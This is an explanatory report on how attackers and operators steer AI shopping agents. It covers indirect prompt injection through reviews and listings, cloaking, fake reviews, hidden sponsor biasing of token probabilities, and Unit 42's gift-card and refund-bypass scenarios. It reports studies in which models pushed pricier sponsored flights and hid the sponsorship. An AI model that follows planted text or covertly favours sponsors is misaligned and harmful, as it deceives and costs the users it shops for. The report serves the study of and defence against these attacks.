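# How attackers profit by steering AI shopping agents

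## How AI shopping agents choose and buy

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to search for goods online, compare them and buy one for a person. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, wrote that chatbots answer questions and retrieve information, while agents carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. An agent can order a kettle as well as recommend one. The company that runs the agent is its *operator*, and the marketplace or shop site where the agent buys is the *platform*.

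A shopping agent chooses products based on what it reads, and people other than the user write nearly all of that text. Some of these people earn money if the agent picks a particular product. *Purchase steering* means covertly pushing an agent towards a product for someone else's gain and against the user's wishes or interests.

### From request to payment

Suppose a user asks for a good coffee machine under $100, delivered by Friday. The agent can easily check the price and delivery date, but it has to work out what "good" means from whatever it finds to read.

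The agent first searches for products, and where it searches depends on the operator's arrangements. Meta's agent, Muse, queries Shopify Catalog, a collection of product data from merchants who run their shops on Shopify's software, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*. It can also use a retailer's website in a browser. Suppose the search returns thirty machines, each with a title, price, star rating and picture, and sellers have paid for a few of the slots. The agent opens four of the product pages and reads the description, specifications, delivery estimate and some of the reviews on each. It has rejected the other twenty-six machines based on a line or two of information about each.

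The agent then compares the four, chooses one, adds it to the basket and fills in the address. The user doesn't have to be watching. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes a shopper who asks for a gift and closes the app, while Muse keeps comparing options until checkout, when it must ask for approval.

Payment comes last and uses separate systems. Muse shows the user the total. Once the user approves, it can pay through Link, a wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, at the more than one million businesses that accept it. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, pay through ChatGPT Wallet. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a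 similar check. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither Link nor ChatGPT Wallet shows the agent the user's real card details. This protects the card but doesn't ensure that the agent chose the right coffee machine, since it made that choice before reaching payment.

### The agent's loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of attacks on agents in a simulated online shop, wrote the agent's working cycle in a few symbols. The user's task is *x*. At step *t* the agent observes a page, *o*ₜ, as HTML code or as a screenshot. The page joins a history,

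*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ},

which already holds the request and everything the agent has seen and done so far. From that history the agent produces an action, *a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ), such as a click or a typed query. The action brings up a new page, and the cycle repeats until the order is ready.

In the coffee machine example, the history at step 1 is one sentence from the user plus the shop's front page, and the agent types a search. Step 2 adds the results page to the history. By step 8, the history might hold that one sentence from the user and several thousand words by sellers and reviewers. Everything stays in the history unless the operator's software trims it, so a line from a review that the agent read at step 4 can still affect what it puts in the basket at step 8.

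A conventional price-comparison script can only copy a number out of the price field. A language model reads the request, the price and the review as one run of text and chooses its next action from all of it. Operators mark which passages came from the user and train models to give those passages priority, but training only makes the model more likely to do so. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data. Operators cannot solve the problem by having the agent ignore page text, because it needs that text to tell one coffee machine from another.

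*Prompt injection* exploits this mixing. An attacker plants instructions in the text that the model works from, and the model follows them. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker's words enter through the user's own input, so that *x* becomes an altered request *x*′. This could happen if a user copied a ready-made "bargain hunter" prompt from a forum without noticing a clause in it that favours one brand. In *indirect prompt injection*, the user's request is unchanged, but the attacker places instructions in content such as a product review, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Wang and colleagues made indirect injection their main test because it matches the ordinary situation, in which the user's request is honest and the page contains an attacker's instructions. It succeeded in 42% to 69% of attacked runs with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the set-up.

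Page text can also influence the agent's choice without giving it instructions. A best-seller claim or a flattering description reaches the model through the same *o*ₜ as a hidden command, and the model processes both in the same pass.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Several parties supply that text, and some can do much more than others. The table shows what each can usually do, though a party that breaks into someone else's systems can do more.

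| Party | What it can alter | What it cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Titles, descriptions, specifications, pictures and prices of their own products; the product data they send to catalogues | Rivals' listings, the platform's ranking code, the agent's instructions |
| Reviewers | The text of their reviews and the stars they give, and so the average rating | The listing itself, the price, other people's reviews |
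| Advertisers | The wording and pictures of their adverts and, through what they bid, how often the adverts appear | Unpaid search results, reviews |
| Outside websites | Everything on their own pages, including buying guides and "best of" lists | The shop's pages, prices and stock |
| Tool makers | The description of a tool the agent can call, such as a price tracker, and the results it returns | The model and the operator's own instructions |
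| Platform | Layout, ranking, badges, which reviews appear first, and whether the agent gets in at all | The user's request, the operator's instructions, outside websites |
| Operator | The model, its standing instructions (the *system prompt*), its tools and what it remembers between sessions | What sellers and reviewers write, though it can filter what reaches the model |

Wang and colleagues confined their attackers to reviews, ratings and the product information that sellers provide. They ruled out changes to the platform's infrastructure, the system prompt, the agent's code or the browser state, reasoning that real reviewers and sellers don't control these. The restriction is sensible for a study of rogue sellers, and it makes the results more telling because the attacks needed only the access that an ordinary marketplace participant has. But the study also assumed a neutral platform.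 Platforms and operators have far more control over what the agent reads than any seller does, and their own revenue may depend on what it buys.

A platform's strongest power is deciding whether a shopping agent can access its shops. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, contrasted Shopify, which opened its merchants' shops to Muse, with Amazon, which blocked Muse from its retail site. Muse therefore can't buy a coffee machine sold only on Amazon, however good it is. Shopify's merchants decide whether their products appear in the catalogue that Muse searches.

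Personal agents also read text that no shop publishes. A user can let Muse read their email, which includes marketing and other messages from strangers. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse also remembers facts the user has mentioned once. Text from emails or remembered facts can end up in the history beside the request for a coffee machine.

### How online selling pays

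These parties care which machine the agent picks because the choice can affect four kinds of income. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic.

A seller lists a coffee machine on a marketplace at $90. It paid $55 for the machine wholesale and spends $8 on delivery. The marketplace takes a *commission*, a percentage of the sale price, which at 15% is $13.50. The seller keeps the remaining $13.50 as its *margin*.

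If the buyer arrived through a link on another website, that website may earn an *affiliate fee*, a small share of the sale that the seller or the platform pays for the referral. At 4% of a $90 sale, the fee is $3.60. Affiliate fees support a lot of product journalism. For example, the technology site Android Authority discloses above Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that it may earn a commission from such links.

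With *paid placement*, sellers pay for a prominent slot in the search results, often by the click. At 50 cents a click, with one click in ten leading to a sale, the slot costs the seller $5 per machine sold, more than a third of its margin.

The seller, the platform and the affiliate earn their money under different conditions. The seller earns only if the agent buys the seller's machine. The platform collects $13.50 on any $90 machine at that commission rate, so it has little reason to prefer one seller's machine to another's unless a seller pays for placement or the platform sells its own machine. The affiliate needs the sale to go through its link, and may not care much which product the buyer gets.

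### Which agents could buy in December 2026

Muse has the clearest usage figures. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a free service for adults, and in the UK that November. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reported that this took a month and a half. Muse also sends email, books travel and draws up exercise plans, so the number of accounts is only an upper limit on how many people in those two countries were shopping with it by then. The number who had let it pay for something is probably much lower.

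OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 Plus plan and, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, noted that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Access to ChatGPT Wallet was narrower. At its launch on 13 November, OpenAI limited it to Pro subscribers in the US, aged 18 or over, with eligible US-issued cards.

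The potential audience is much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) puts paying users at nearly 100 million by the end of September. Neither figure shows how many people let an agent buy for them. OpenAI has also changed its approach to shopping before. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 it was focusing on helping people find and compare products.

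The firmest figure on Instinct, a start-up whose agent can also telephone restaurants, is its funding. It raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent*), which reflects what investors expect of it. Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, described both Instinct and Muse as starting to gain traction in shopping. Amazon, Google and Walmart also have AI shoppers.

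Many people seem more willing to take an AI system's advice than to let it buy for them. Sataua cites a *Vogue Business* survey in which only 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history. She also cites a 693% jump in traffic from AI assistants and chatbots to retail websites during the 2025 holiday season. The percentage doesn't show how large that traffic was, but it suggests that people are asking assistants what to buy and then making the purchase themselves. An attacker who steers the recommendation can reach these shoppers too, even though no agent handles the checkout.

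All three agents require a human to agree to pay. Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check every time. Instinct can pay through Stripe's Link wallet, which requires biometric approval for each purchase and does not accept a password instead. These requirements may loosen, as Steele reported that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

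User approval catches some mistakes better than others. GeekRadar points out that the total can look plausible when the price is correct but the shoe size is wrong. A user who sees a coffee machine at $92 can quickly confirm that it costs less than $100, but would have to redo the shopping to find out that a better one was listed further down the search results at $74.

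## What separates steering from advertising and persuasion

An agent that buys a $92 coffee machine when a better one costs $74 may have chosen badly, or it may have trusted an advert or a fake review. The purchase looks the same in each case, so deciding whether someone steered it requires asking how the agent chose that machine and what the user knew about it.

Sellers often influence purchases legitimately. An honest description gives the agent facts that bear on the request, such as the size of the water tank. With disclosed advertising, a seller pays for attention and the user can see that it paid. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means editing one's own content so that AI systems show or recommend it more often. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* describes it as a twist on search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to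 rank highly in web search. A seller can do GEO honestly or dishonestly, so the term doesn't indicate whether a practice is legitimate.

Theft is easier to tell apart from steering. A thief takes money or card details that the user never agreed to hand over, whereas in a steered purchase the user approves the total, the payment is valid and the product arrives, as in any ordinary sale. Attackers can use prompt injection for either purpose. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT most often try to make it send secrets from a conversation to an outsider. The check OpenAI built to catch such leaks would find little in a steered purchase, where the only data sent out is an order the user approved.

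### Four marks that fall short

Steering can be done entirely with true statements. An assistant could accurately list every fault of the $74 machine and leave out those of the $92 one. A seller who mistypes a machine's weight, on the other hand, has published a falsehood without steering anyone. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports something close to the first case among chatbots told to promote certain e-books. The chatbots attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and these two practices were better predictors of a shopper choosing a promoted book than any form of praise. The chatbots rarely made up facts.

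Whether text is hidden from the user also can't, by itself, separate steering from advertising and persuasion. Shops write text for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and sighted visitors never see it. Google bans hidden text that serves solely to manipulate search engines, but allows screen-reader text and sections that open when a visitor clicks on them. Visible text can still deceive shoppers, who may read a fabricated review without knowing that the seller wrote it.

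Commands addressed to the buyer are often useful. A page might tell customers to order the 54 mm filter basket because the 58 mm one doesn't fit, and an agent that obeys serves its user well. Attackers also don't have to sound as if they are giving orders. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception used on people. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a work meeting and claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. In tests with one particular user request, it worked half the time. That email still contained instructions, disguised as routine office work, but a fabricated review can steer an agent without any.

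The last possible test is whether the user would reject the result. People return honestly described goods every day, so rejection doesn't prove steering, and an experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows that people can also accept results they were steered to. The researchers asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a real catalogue, in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to persuade. Each participant could then swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. A test based on regret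 would therefore classify most of those purchases as unsteered, although the chatbot had redirected a large share of them.

### A test in two parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a better test, which the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980. He asked whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's putative will, meaning roughly what they would want if asked. The second question is about the interference rather than the outcome, so a reader can enjoy the book and still object to having unknowingly taken a salesman's advice.

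Goodin had one target in mind, but when someone uses a shopping agent, the agent is influenced and the user is kept unaware. Adapting the test to this case gives a fuller definition of purchase steering. Someone steers a purchase when they move the agent's choice towards a product for their own or a sponsor's gain, keep the user from knowing about that influence or who is behind it, and do so in a way that the user would refuse or that leaves the user worse off.

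Saying that someone is "worse off" requires a comparison. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) broke manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and found each of them hard to define or measure. One approach they review is to judge harm by whether the person would have been better off, on balance, had the act never happened. Researchers can test this directly with a shopping agent, though not with a person, by giving it the same request and the same pages many times, with and without the suspect text, and counting what it buys.

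The user's putative will is harder to establish, because some people would happily let an agent they use for free favour its sponsors, while others would be furious. The definition also leaves out open pressure, such as a countdown clock on a product page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for any account of manipulation based on hidden influence, since nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but not hidden. This omission seems acceptable here, because a user who can see the pressure can tell the agent to ignore it.

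### Applying the test

Advertising a product truthfully as a best-seller is ordinary selling, even if the seller knows that an AI agent may give the claim far more weight than it deserves. Many shoppers would want their agent to consider this fact, and they can still see the claim and discount it themselves. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early map of attacks on AI agents, describes hypothetical malicious sellers who insert best-seller keywords, flood a shop with fake reviews and hide messages in product pictures. The keywords belong with the other two tactics when the best-seller claim is misleading.

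A truthful rewrite aimed at AI readers usually isn't steering either. A seller might replace a paragraph about the joy of mornings with a plain list of pressure, capacity and warranty, because language models pick out such details easily. The user loses nothing by this. It becomes steering if the seller shows agents a flattering page and people a different one. Google calls this *cloaking* and treats it as spam, along with attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google clarified the rule for AI answers on 15 May 2026 and added no restrictions beyond those that already applied to ordinary results.

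A fabricated review is steering, even if it contains no command and the product turns out to be decent. The user believes a customer wrote it, and would not want an agent to rely on a seller's claims presented as a customer's opinion.

Whether text hidden from people counts as steering depends on its purpose. If a seller hides a request that agents prefer its machine, it meets both parts of the test, because the user is unaware of the request and would refuse it. It is harder to call a correct voltage printed in white on white steering, since few users would mind their agent knowing it, though Google could treat the text as spam if its sole purpose was to manipulate search engines. A platform still has good reason to ban all hidden text, because it can detect white text more easily than it can judge a seller's motives.

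A labelled sponsored result is advertising as long as the label reaches the user. A shopper sees the label on a search page, but an agent may read it, choose the sponsored product, and show the user only the product and the total price for approval. In that case, the seller and the platform disclosed the payment, but the operator's software did not pass the disclosure on to the user.

Sponsorship labels also did little to counter the chatbot's persuasion. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but used neutral descriptions, 26.8% chose one, close to the search engine's figure, so persuasion accounted for most of the effect.

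### When the operator favours a sponsor

An operator can steer its own agent with one line in the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such a line. Each model acted as a travel assistant on a flight-booking site and was instructed to favour three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai that day, and the model was given two flights with similar timetables, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Some users had well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeon, while others were warehouse workers or single parents.

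Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials. With less well-off users, only eight models recommended it more than half the time. Letting models reason before answering raised the sponsored rate by an average of 17.5 percentage points for well-off users and had no clear average effect for less well-off users.

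In a second experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. Most models brought up the sponsored one anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in as many as 94% of trials. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, which Wu and colleagues suggest could break US rules on deceptive practices. The researchers found no false statement about either flight in any reply, so a test that looks only for false statements would have missed this behavior.

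The experiments tested whether models obey a sponsor's instruction, and they don't show that any operator gives one. The set-up was also narrow, with two flights that differed mainly in price and an assistant that had no web access, tools or memory. Newer versions of GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest models tested, have since come out. Instructing models to favour the user helped with many of them but not all. Even when told to act only in the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

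In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two of the original 23. The ten open-weight models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. GPT-4o did so in 45%, well below the roughly 71% they inferred from the original results. Small technical choices greatly affected the results. When the model that graded the answers had too little room to finish its reasoning, the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many models comply.

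Maier and colleagues also found that the models could compare the flights well. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the sponsored rate fell to 1.0% in the ten open-weight models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. Few shoppers would think to ask for such a table unless they already suspected a problem.

A system prompt is at least a piece of text that someone could leak. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes a method that leaves no such text. A language model writes by assigning a probability *P*(*w*) to each possible next word or word fragment *w* and then drawing one. An operator can adjust those probabilities just before the draw:

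*P*′(*w*) ∝ *P*(*w*) · exp(λ*s*(*w*)),

where *s*(*w*) is a score that is higher for words the sponsor likes and λ sets the strength of the push. Suppose a model would name Brand A 20% of the time and Brand B 80%. If the operator multiplies A's weight by four, the two weights become equal and each brand comes up half the time. Brand B still appears often, so nothing looks censored.

Camargo proves that outsiders cannot tell from the answers alone whether an operator has applied such a push. With a suitable *s*, an operator can turn the model's probabilities into any others that use only words the model could already have produced. A differently trained model could have those same probabilities without a push. Someone who collects thousands of recommendations can show that an assistant favours Brand A, but needs access to the operator's systems or other outside evidence to learn whether Brand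 A paid.

### Whether to call it an attack

An operator that favours a sponsor does not fit the security meaning of "attack" well. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The operator wrote the agent's standing instructions and can change them without breaking into anything. People are also used to this kind of favouritism. They expect a car dealer's staff to recommend the dealer's cars, and might expect a flight-booking site's assistant to push the site's partners. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users may leave if they find the advice poor, which gives operators a reason for restraint.

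That restraint depends on users noticing. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to hide their persuasion, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and participants identified the promoted books with under 10% accuracy on average. The user loses the same amount whoever causes the loss, which was roughly $500 to $1,000 a ticket in the flight experiment. A personal agent also differs from the car dealer's staff because people ask it to shop on their behalf across many sellers, much as they might hire a broker. A broker who secretly takes a seller's money betrays the client, even without a break-in.

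The broker comparison is stronger for agents such as Muse and Dots, which their makers offer as personal agents. If such an agent secretly favoured a sponsor in a way its user would refuse, that would be purchase steering. It is still more useful to reserve "attack" for what outsiders do, because the defences differ. An operator can train its model to distrust a seller's hidden text, but that training doesn't protect the user when the operator itself is taking the sponsor's money.

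## How a steered purchase makes money

The operator of a shopping agent can charge sponsors for favouring their products. Most outsiders who steer an agent earn money only if the purchase goes through and nobody reverses it.

### Who gets paid

In the simplest scheme, a seller plants text that makes the agent choose its product more often, or keep choosing it at a higher price, and collects its margin on each sale. The seller doesn't need to tamper with the payment system. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, the malicious merchant controlled only product descriptions, where it hid instructions to rank its product first. For the seller to profit, the agent has to read the text and act on it, and the user has to approve the order and not return the goods for a refund. The platform can also see which seller gained, because the money goes to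 a registered account, though the seller can deny having written a suspicious review.

To earn a fee, an affiliate has to steer the agent to the shop through the affiliate's own link. Under Amazon's *Associates Program Policies*, an affiliate earns a fee only when a customer clicks the affiliate's link and orders within a session of at most 24 hours. The link may not register if an agent does the shopping. According to the trade site Affilitizer, tracking that relies on the user's browser fails when the agent visits the shop instead. Amazon can also take back the fee. According to ConductAtlas' *Non-Qualifying Transaction and Fee Reversal*, orders earn no fee if they are returned, cancelled or, in Amazon's judgment, not made in good faith.

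Critics accuse some shopping tools of claiming fees for sales they did not bring about. Fashion Law Journal's *The Phia scandal* recounts a July 2026 Bloomberg report that Phia, an AI-powered shopping app, did this. Edelman's *Forced Clicks and Stand-Down Violations by Shopping Plugin Phia* describes a setting that opens affiliate links without user action, most often at the shopping cart or checkout. The shopper still gets the product they chose, so this diverts a commission without steering a purchase. Such cases do show that affiliates can be traced and punished. Almost two decades ago, Edelman reported two eBay affiliates for a similar practice, and both served time in jail. Critics also accused the browser extension Honey of replacing other people's affiliate links with its own. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Rakuten drops Honey extension amid affiliate fraud row* (2026) reported that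 Honey lost access to around 2,000 clients when Rakuten removed it from its advertising network.

A fake shop takes the payment and sends nothing. Visa warns that criminals can design such shops to attract AI agents, with prices far below the market rate and pages that pass automated security checks. They can then use the card details for other purchases. A single-use card number, such as the ones Link issues, should prevent that reuse and limit the thief to one payment per victim. The thief still has to withdraw the money before buyers complain, because a bank can reverse a disputed card payment (a *chargeback*). A counterfeiter faces less risk of a chargeback because a parcel arrives and some buyers never notice that the product is fake. Disputes may also be harder to settle when an agent made the purchase. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the payment can look in order even if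 the user never meant to buy that item from that seller.

Firms that sell promotion can collect their money before anyone knows whether it worked. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a Singapore operation that sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, in packages costing $139 to $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. Its owner used generative AI to vary the writing style and add small imperfections, then paid people recruited on Telegram to post the reviews. He offered to replace any that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number bought, so he evidently expected some to be detected. A firm like this could sell text aimed at AI agents without changing much else, but it would also be traceable through its payments and clients. Singapore's competition regulator identified the owner and 45 businesses that admitted buying from him, and required them all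 to stop and to publish apologies for six months.

A seller could instead try to suppress a rival. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in the Facebook groups it monitored bought only positive reviews. The researchers' explanation is that a fake review of a rival's product costs more, because the attacker has to pay the product's full price, and that the rival's lost sales scatter among many competitors. Suppose an agent chooses the rival in 30% of sessions and the attacker's product in 10%, and an attack stops it from choosing the rival. If the remaining products pick up those sessions in proportion to their existing shares, the attacker gains about 4 percentage points and the other products together gain about 26. Suppression therefore makes most sense where there are only two or three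 serious competitors.

AI agents could make it cheaper to suppress a rival product, since one review containing a planted instruction may affect every agent that reads it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested this threat by adding an instruction to one randomly chosen review to stop an agent from buying the product. A platform would have trouble tracing such an attack to its sponsor because every competitor benefits, so it would have to work from the reviewer's account and payment records.

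### Where promotion becomes theft

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two schemes that go beyond promotion. Its researchers created both scenarios with the help of language models, and neither is an observed crime.

In the gift card scenario, a thief runs a website that collects discount codes. When an agent visits it to look for a coupon, hidden text makes the agent add a $100 digital gift card to the user's order, addressed to the thief. If the checkout screen shows only a total, the user may mistake the extra $100 for tax and fees and approve the order. The thief has to spend or resell the card before anyone cancels it, and the retailer's order record contains the email address that received it. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer faces the chargeback.

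The other scenario targets the retailer's refunds. A fraudster lists a cheap item with hidden text telling any agent that handles a return to skip checking that the item was sent back, so the retailer refunds items that were never returned. Unit 42 imagines organised groups making 10,000 such returns in an hour. The scheme depends on a poorly built refund system and would fail if the retailer's own software waited for a delivery scan before issuing a refund.

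The user approves the total in the gift card scenario, so approval alone doesn't separate promotion from theft. That scenario is theft because the user pays for something they never asked for, and the thief doesn't need a product to sell. A seller who uses a fabricated review to sell a real coffee machine for $92 is still promoting a product, even if the user gets a bad deal. The fake shop is also theft because its operator never intends to deliver.

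### When steering pays

A *session* is one shopping task that an agent carries out. The attacker's expected profit, meaning the average over many similar attempts, is

expected profit = *N* × Δ*s* × *m* − *C* − *p* × *F*.

*N* is the number of sessions in which the agent reads the manipulated text. The *selection rate*, *s*, is the share of those sessions in which the agent chooses the attacker's product, and Δ*s* is how much the attack raises it. The margin, *m*, is what the attacker keeps from each extra sale. *C* is the cost of the attack, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *F* is the penalty, including any fine and the value of a lost seller account.

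Suppose a seller earns $10 on each sale of a $50 product that appears in 10,000 sessions. An attack that costs $200 raises the selection rate from 10% to 20%. The 1,000 extra sales add $10,000 in profit, or $9,800 after the cost of the attack. If being caught costs $50,000, the expected penalty equals that gain when *p*, the probability of being caught, is 9,800 ÷ 50,000, or 19.6%. At higher probabilities, the attack loses money on average.

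Returns and fees lower this threshold. Suppose buyers send back one in five of the extra items and each return costs the seller $8 in postage and repacking. The seller then earns $10 on 800 items and loses $8 on 200, for a total of $6,400. An affiliate on a 4% commission earns only $2 per $50 item, and nothing on returned items. That rate is similar to the 4.5% that Amazon's *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement* gives for kitchen goods.

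| Who runs the attack | Income from extra sales | Gain after the $200 cost | Chance of being caught at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, no returns | $10,000 | $9,800 | 19.6% |
| Seller, one in five returned | $6,400 | $6,200 | 12.4% |
| Seller who also pays a 4% affiliate fee, one in five returned | $4,800 | $4,600 | 9.2% |
| Affiliate on 4%, no returns | $2,000 | $1,800 | 3.6% |
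| Affiliate on 4%, one in five returned | $1,600 | $1,400 | 2.8% |

The affiliate would double its fees if its link also captured the 1,000 sales that the product would have made anyway. The seller can earn much less if it can't resell returned products. If it loses $30 on each return, a return rate of 25% eliminates its entire margin.

The seller could also have gained the extra sales honestly, through advertising. If advertising costs $5 per sale, as in the earlier coffee machine example, the seller keeps $5,000 from 1,000 extra sales. If no buyers return the product, steering is worth only $4,800 more than advertising, and a 9.6% chance of being caught cancels that advantage.

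A seller may prefer to raise its price. If the selection rate stays at 10% and the price goes up by $5, the seller collects $5 more on each of its 1,000 sales, less the platform's commission. How much it can raise the price depends on how large a price difference the planted text can offset.

### Will steering be common?

The argument that steering AI shopping agents will be profitable has five premises: agents reach many shoppers, manipulation works, each sale leaves a worthwhile margin, attacks cost little and punishment is weak. Fake reviews are a useful precedent for testing most of them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. It found about 23 such groups on an average day, with 568 review requests in each. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review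 and got the money back from the seller.

Agents' overall reach is large and growing. TechRadar's *When AI agents start shopping for us*, written by an executive at a fraud-prevention company, reports that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI for product research. Unit 42 cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that AI agents will handle 15% to 25% of online shopping by 2030. But a seller reaches only the sessions in which an agent reads its page. Suppose one in a hundred of Muse's 10 million account holders asks for a coffee machine in a year. If the agent opens four of thirty product pages in each of those 100,000 sessions, an average machine's page is read about 13,000 times. The 10,000 sessions in the worked example are therefore plausible for a popular type of product over most of a year. A seller of replacement filter baskets might reach only 500, which would reduce its gain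 to $300, and a 0.6% chance of being caught would cancel that gain.

Attacks can spread more easily among AI agents that trade shares than among shopping agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of trading agents, puts the cost of generating a false news item at less than a cent and the cost of each extra victim at zero, because all the agents read the same feed. Shopping agents looking for different things read different pages, but an attacker can reach more of them with the same text by planting it in a widely read buying guide.

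Evidence from fake reviews suggests that manipulation has a smaller effect than the doubling in the worked example. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li modelled the Amazon market using data on the same kind of review buyers and estimated that unit sales rose by an average of 27.2%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. That increase would raise the selection rate from 10% to about 12.7%, reducing the gain to $2,520 and the threshold to 5%. The effect on human shoppers also faded. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that average ratings returned to their earlier level within two to four weeks, and that sales fell significantly once the campaigns ended.

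Agents may be easier to steer than people, since they can follow planted instructions and also believe false praise. The success rates Wang and colleagues measured suggest larger rises are possible, though newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested. A large rise is hard to sustain if competitors copy the attack, because they can't all double their share of the same sessions.

Margins vary widely between products, and this affects who has most reason to cheat. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio worked out how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. Let λ be the share of the price left after production costs. With average US sales tax, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon commission of 8%, and no extra payment to the reviewer, the break-even number of sales is

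*Q* = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08).

The top of the fraction is the cost of the review and the bottom is the profit on one genuine sale, both as shares of the price. A $25 product that costs $15 to make has λ = 0.4 and needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of the review. If it costs $20 to make, λ is 0.2 and it needs 8.1. Products that are cheaper to make are therefore better candidates for fake reviews, and the same logic applies to steering an agent. Buyers may also be more likely to return these products. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, and those reviews focused more on product quality.

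The assumption of low cost is well supported. By the same formula, one fake review of the product that costs $15 to make costs the seller about $19, so the $200 in the worked example would buy ten. A seller that edits its own listing pays almost nothing to post the text, though it may need to test the wording on several agents and repeat the work when operators change their models.

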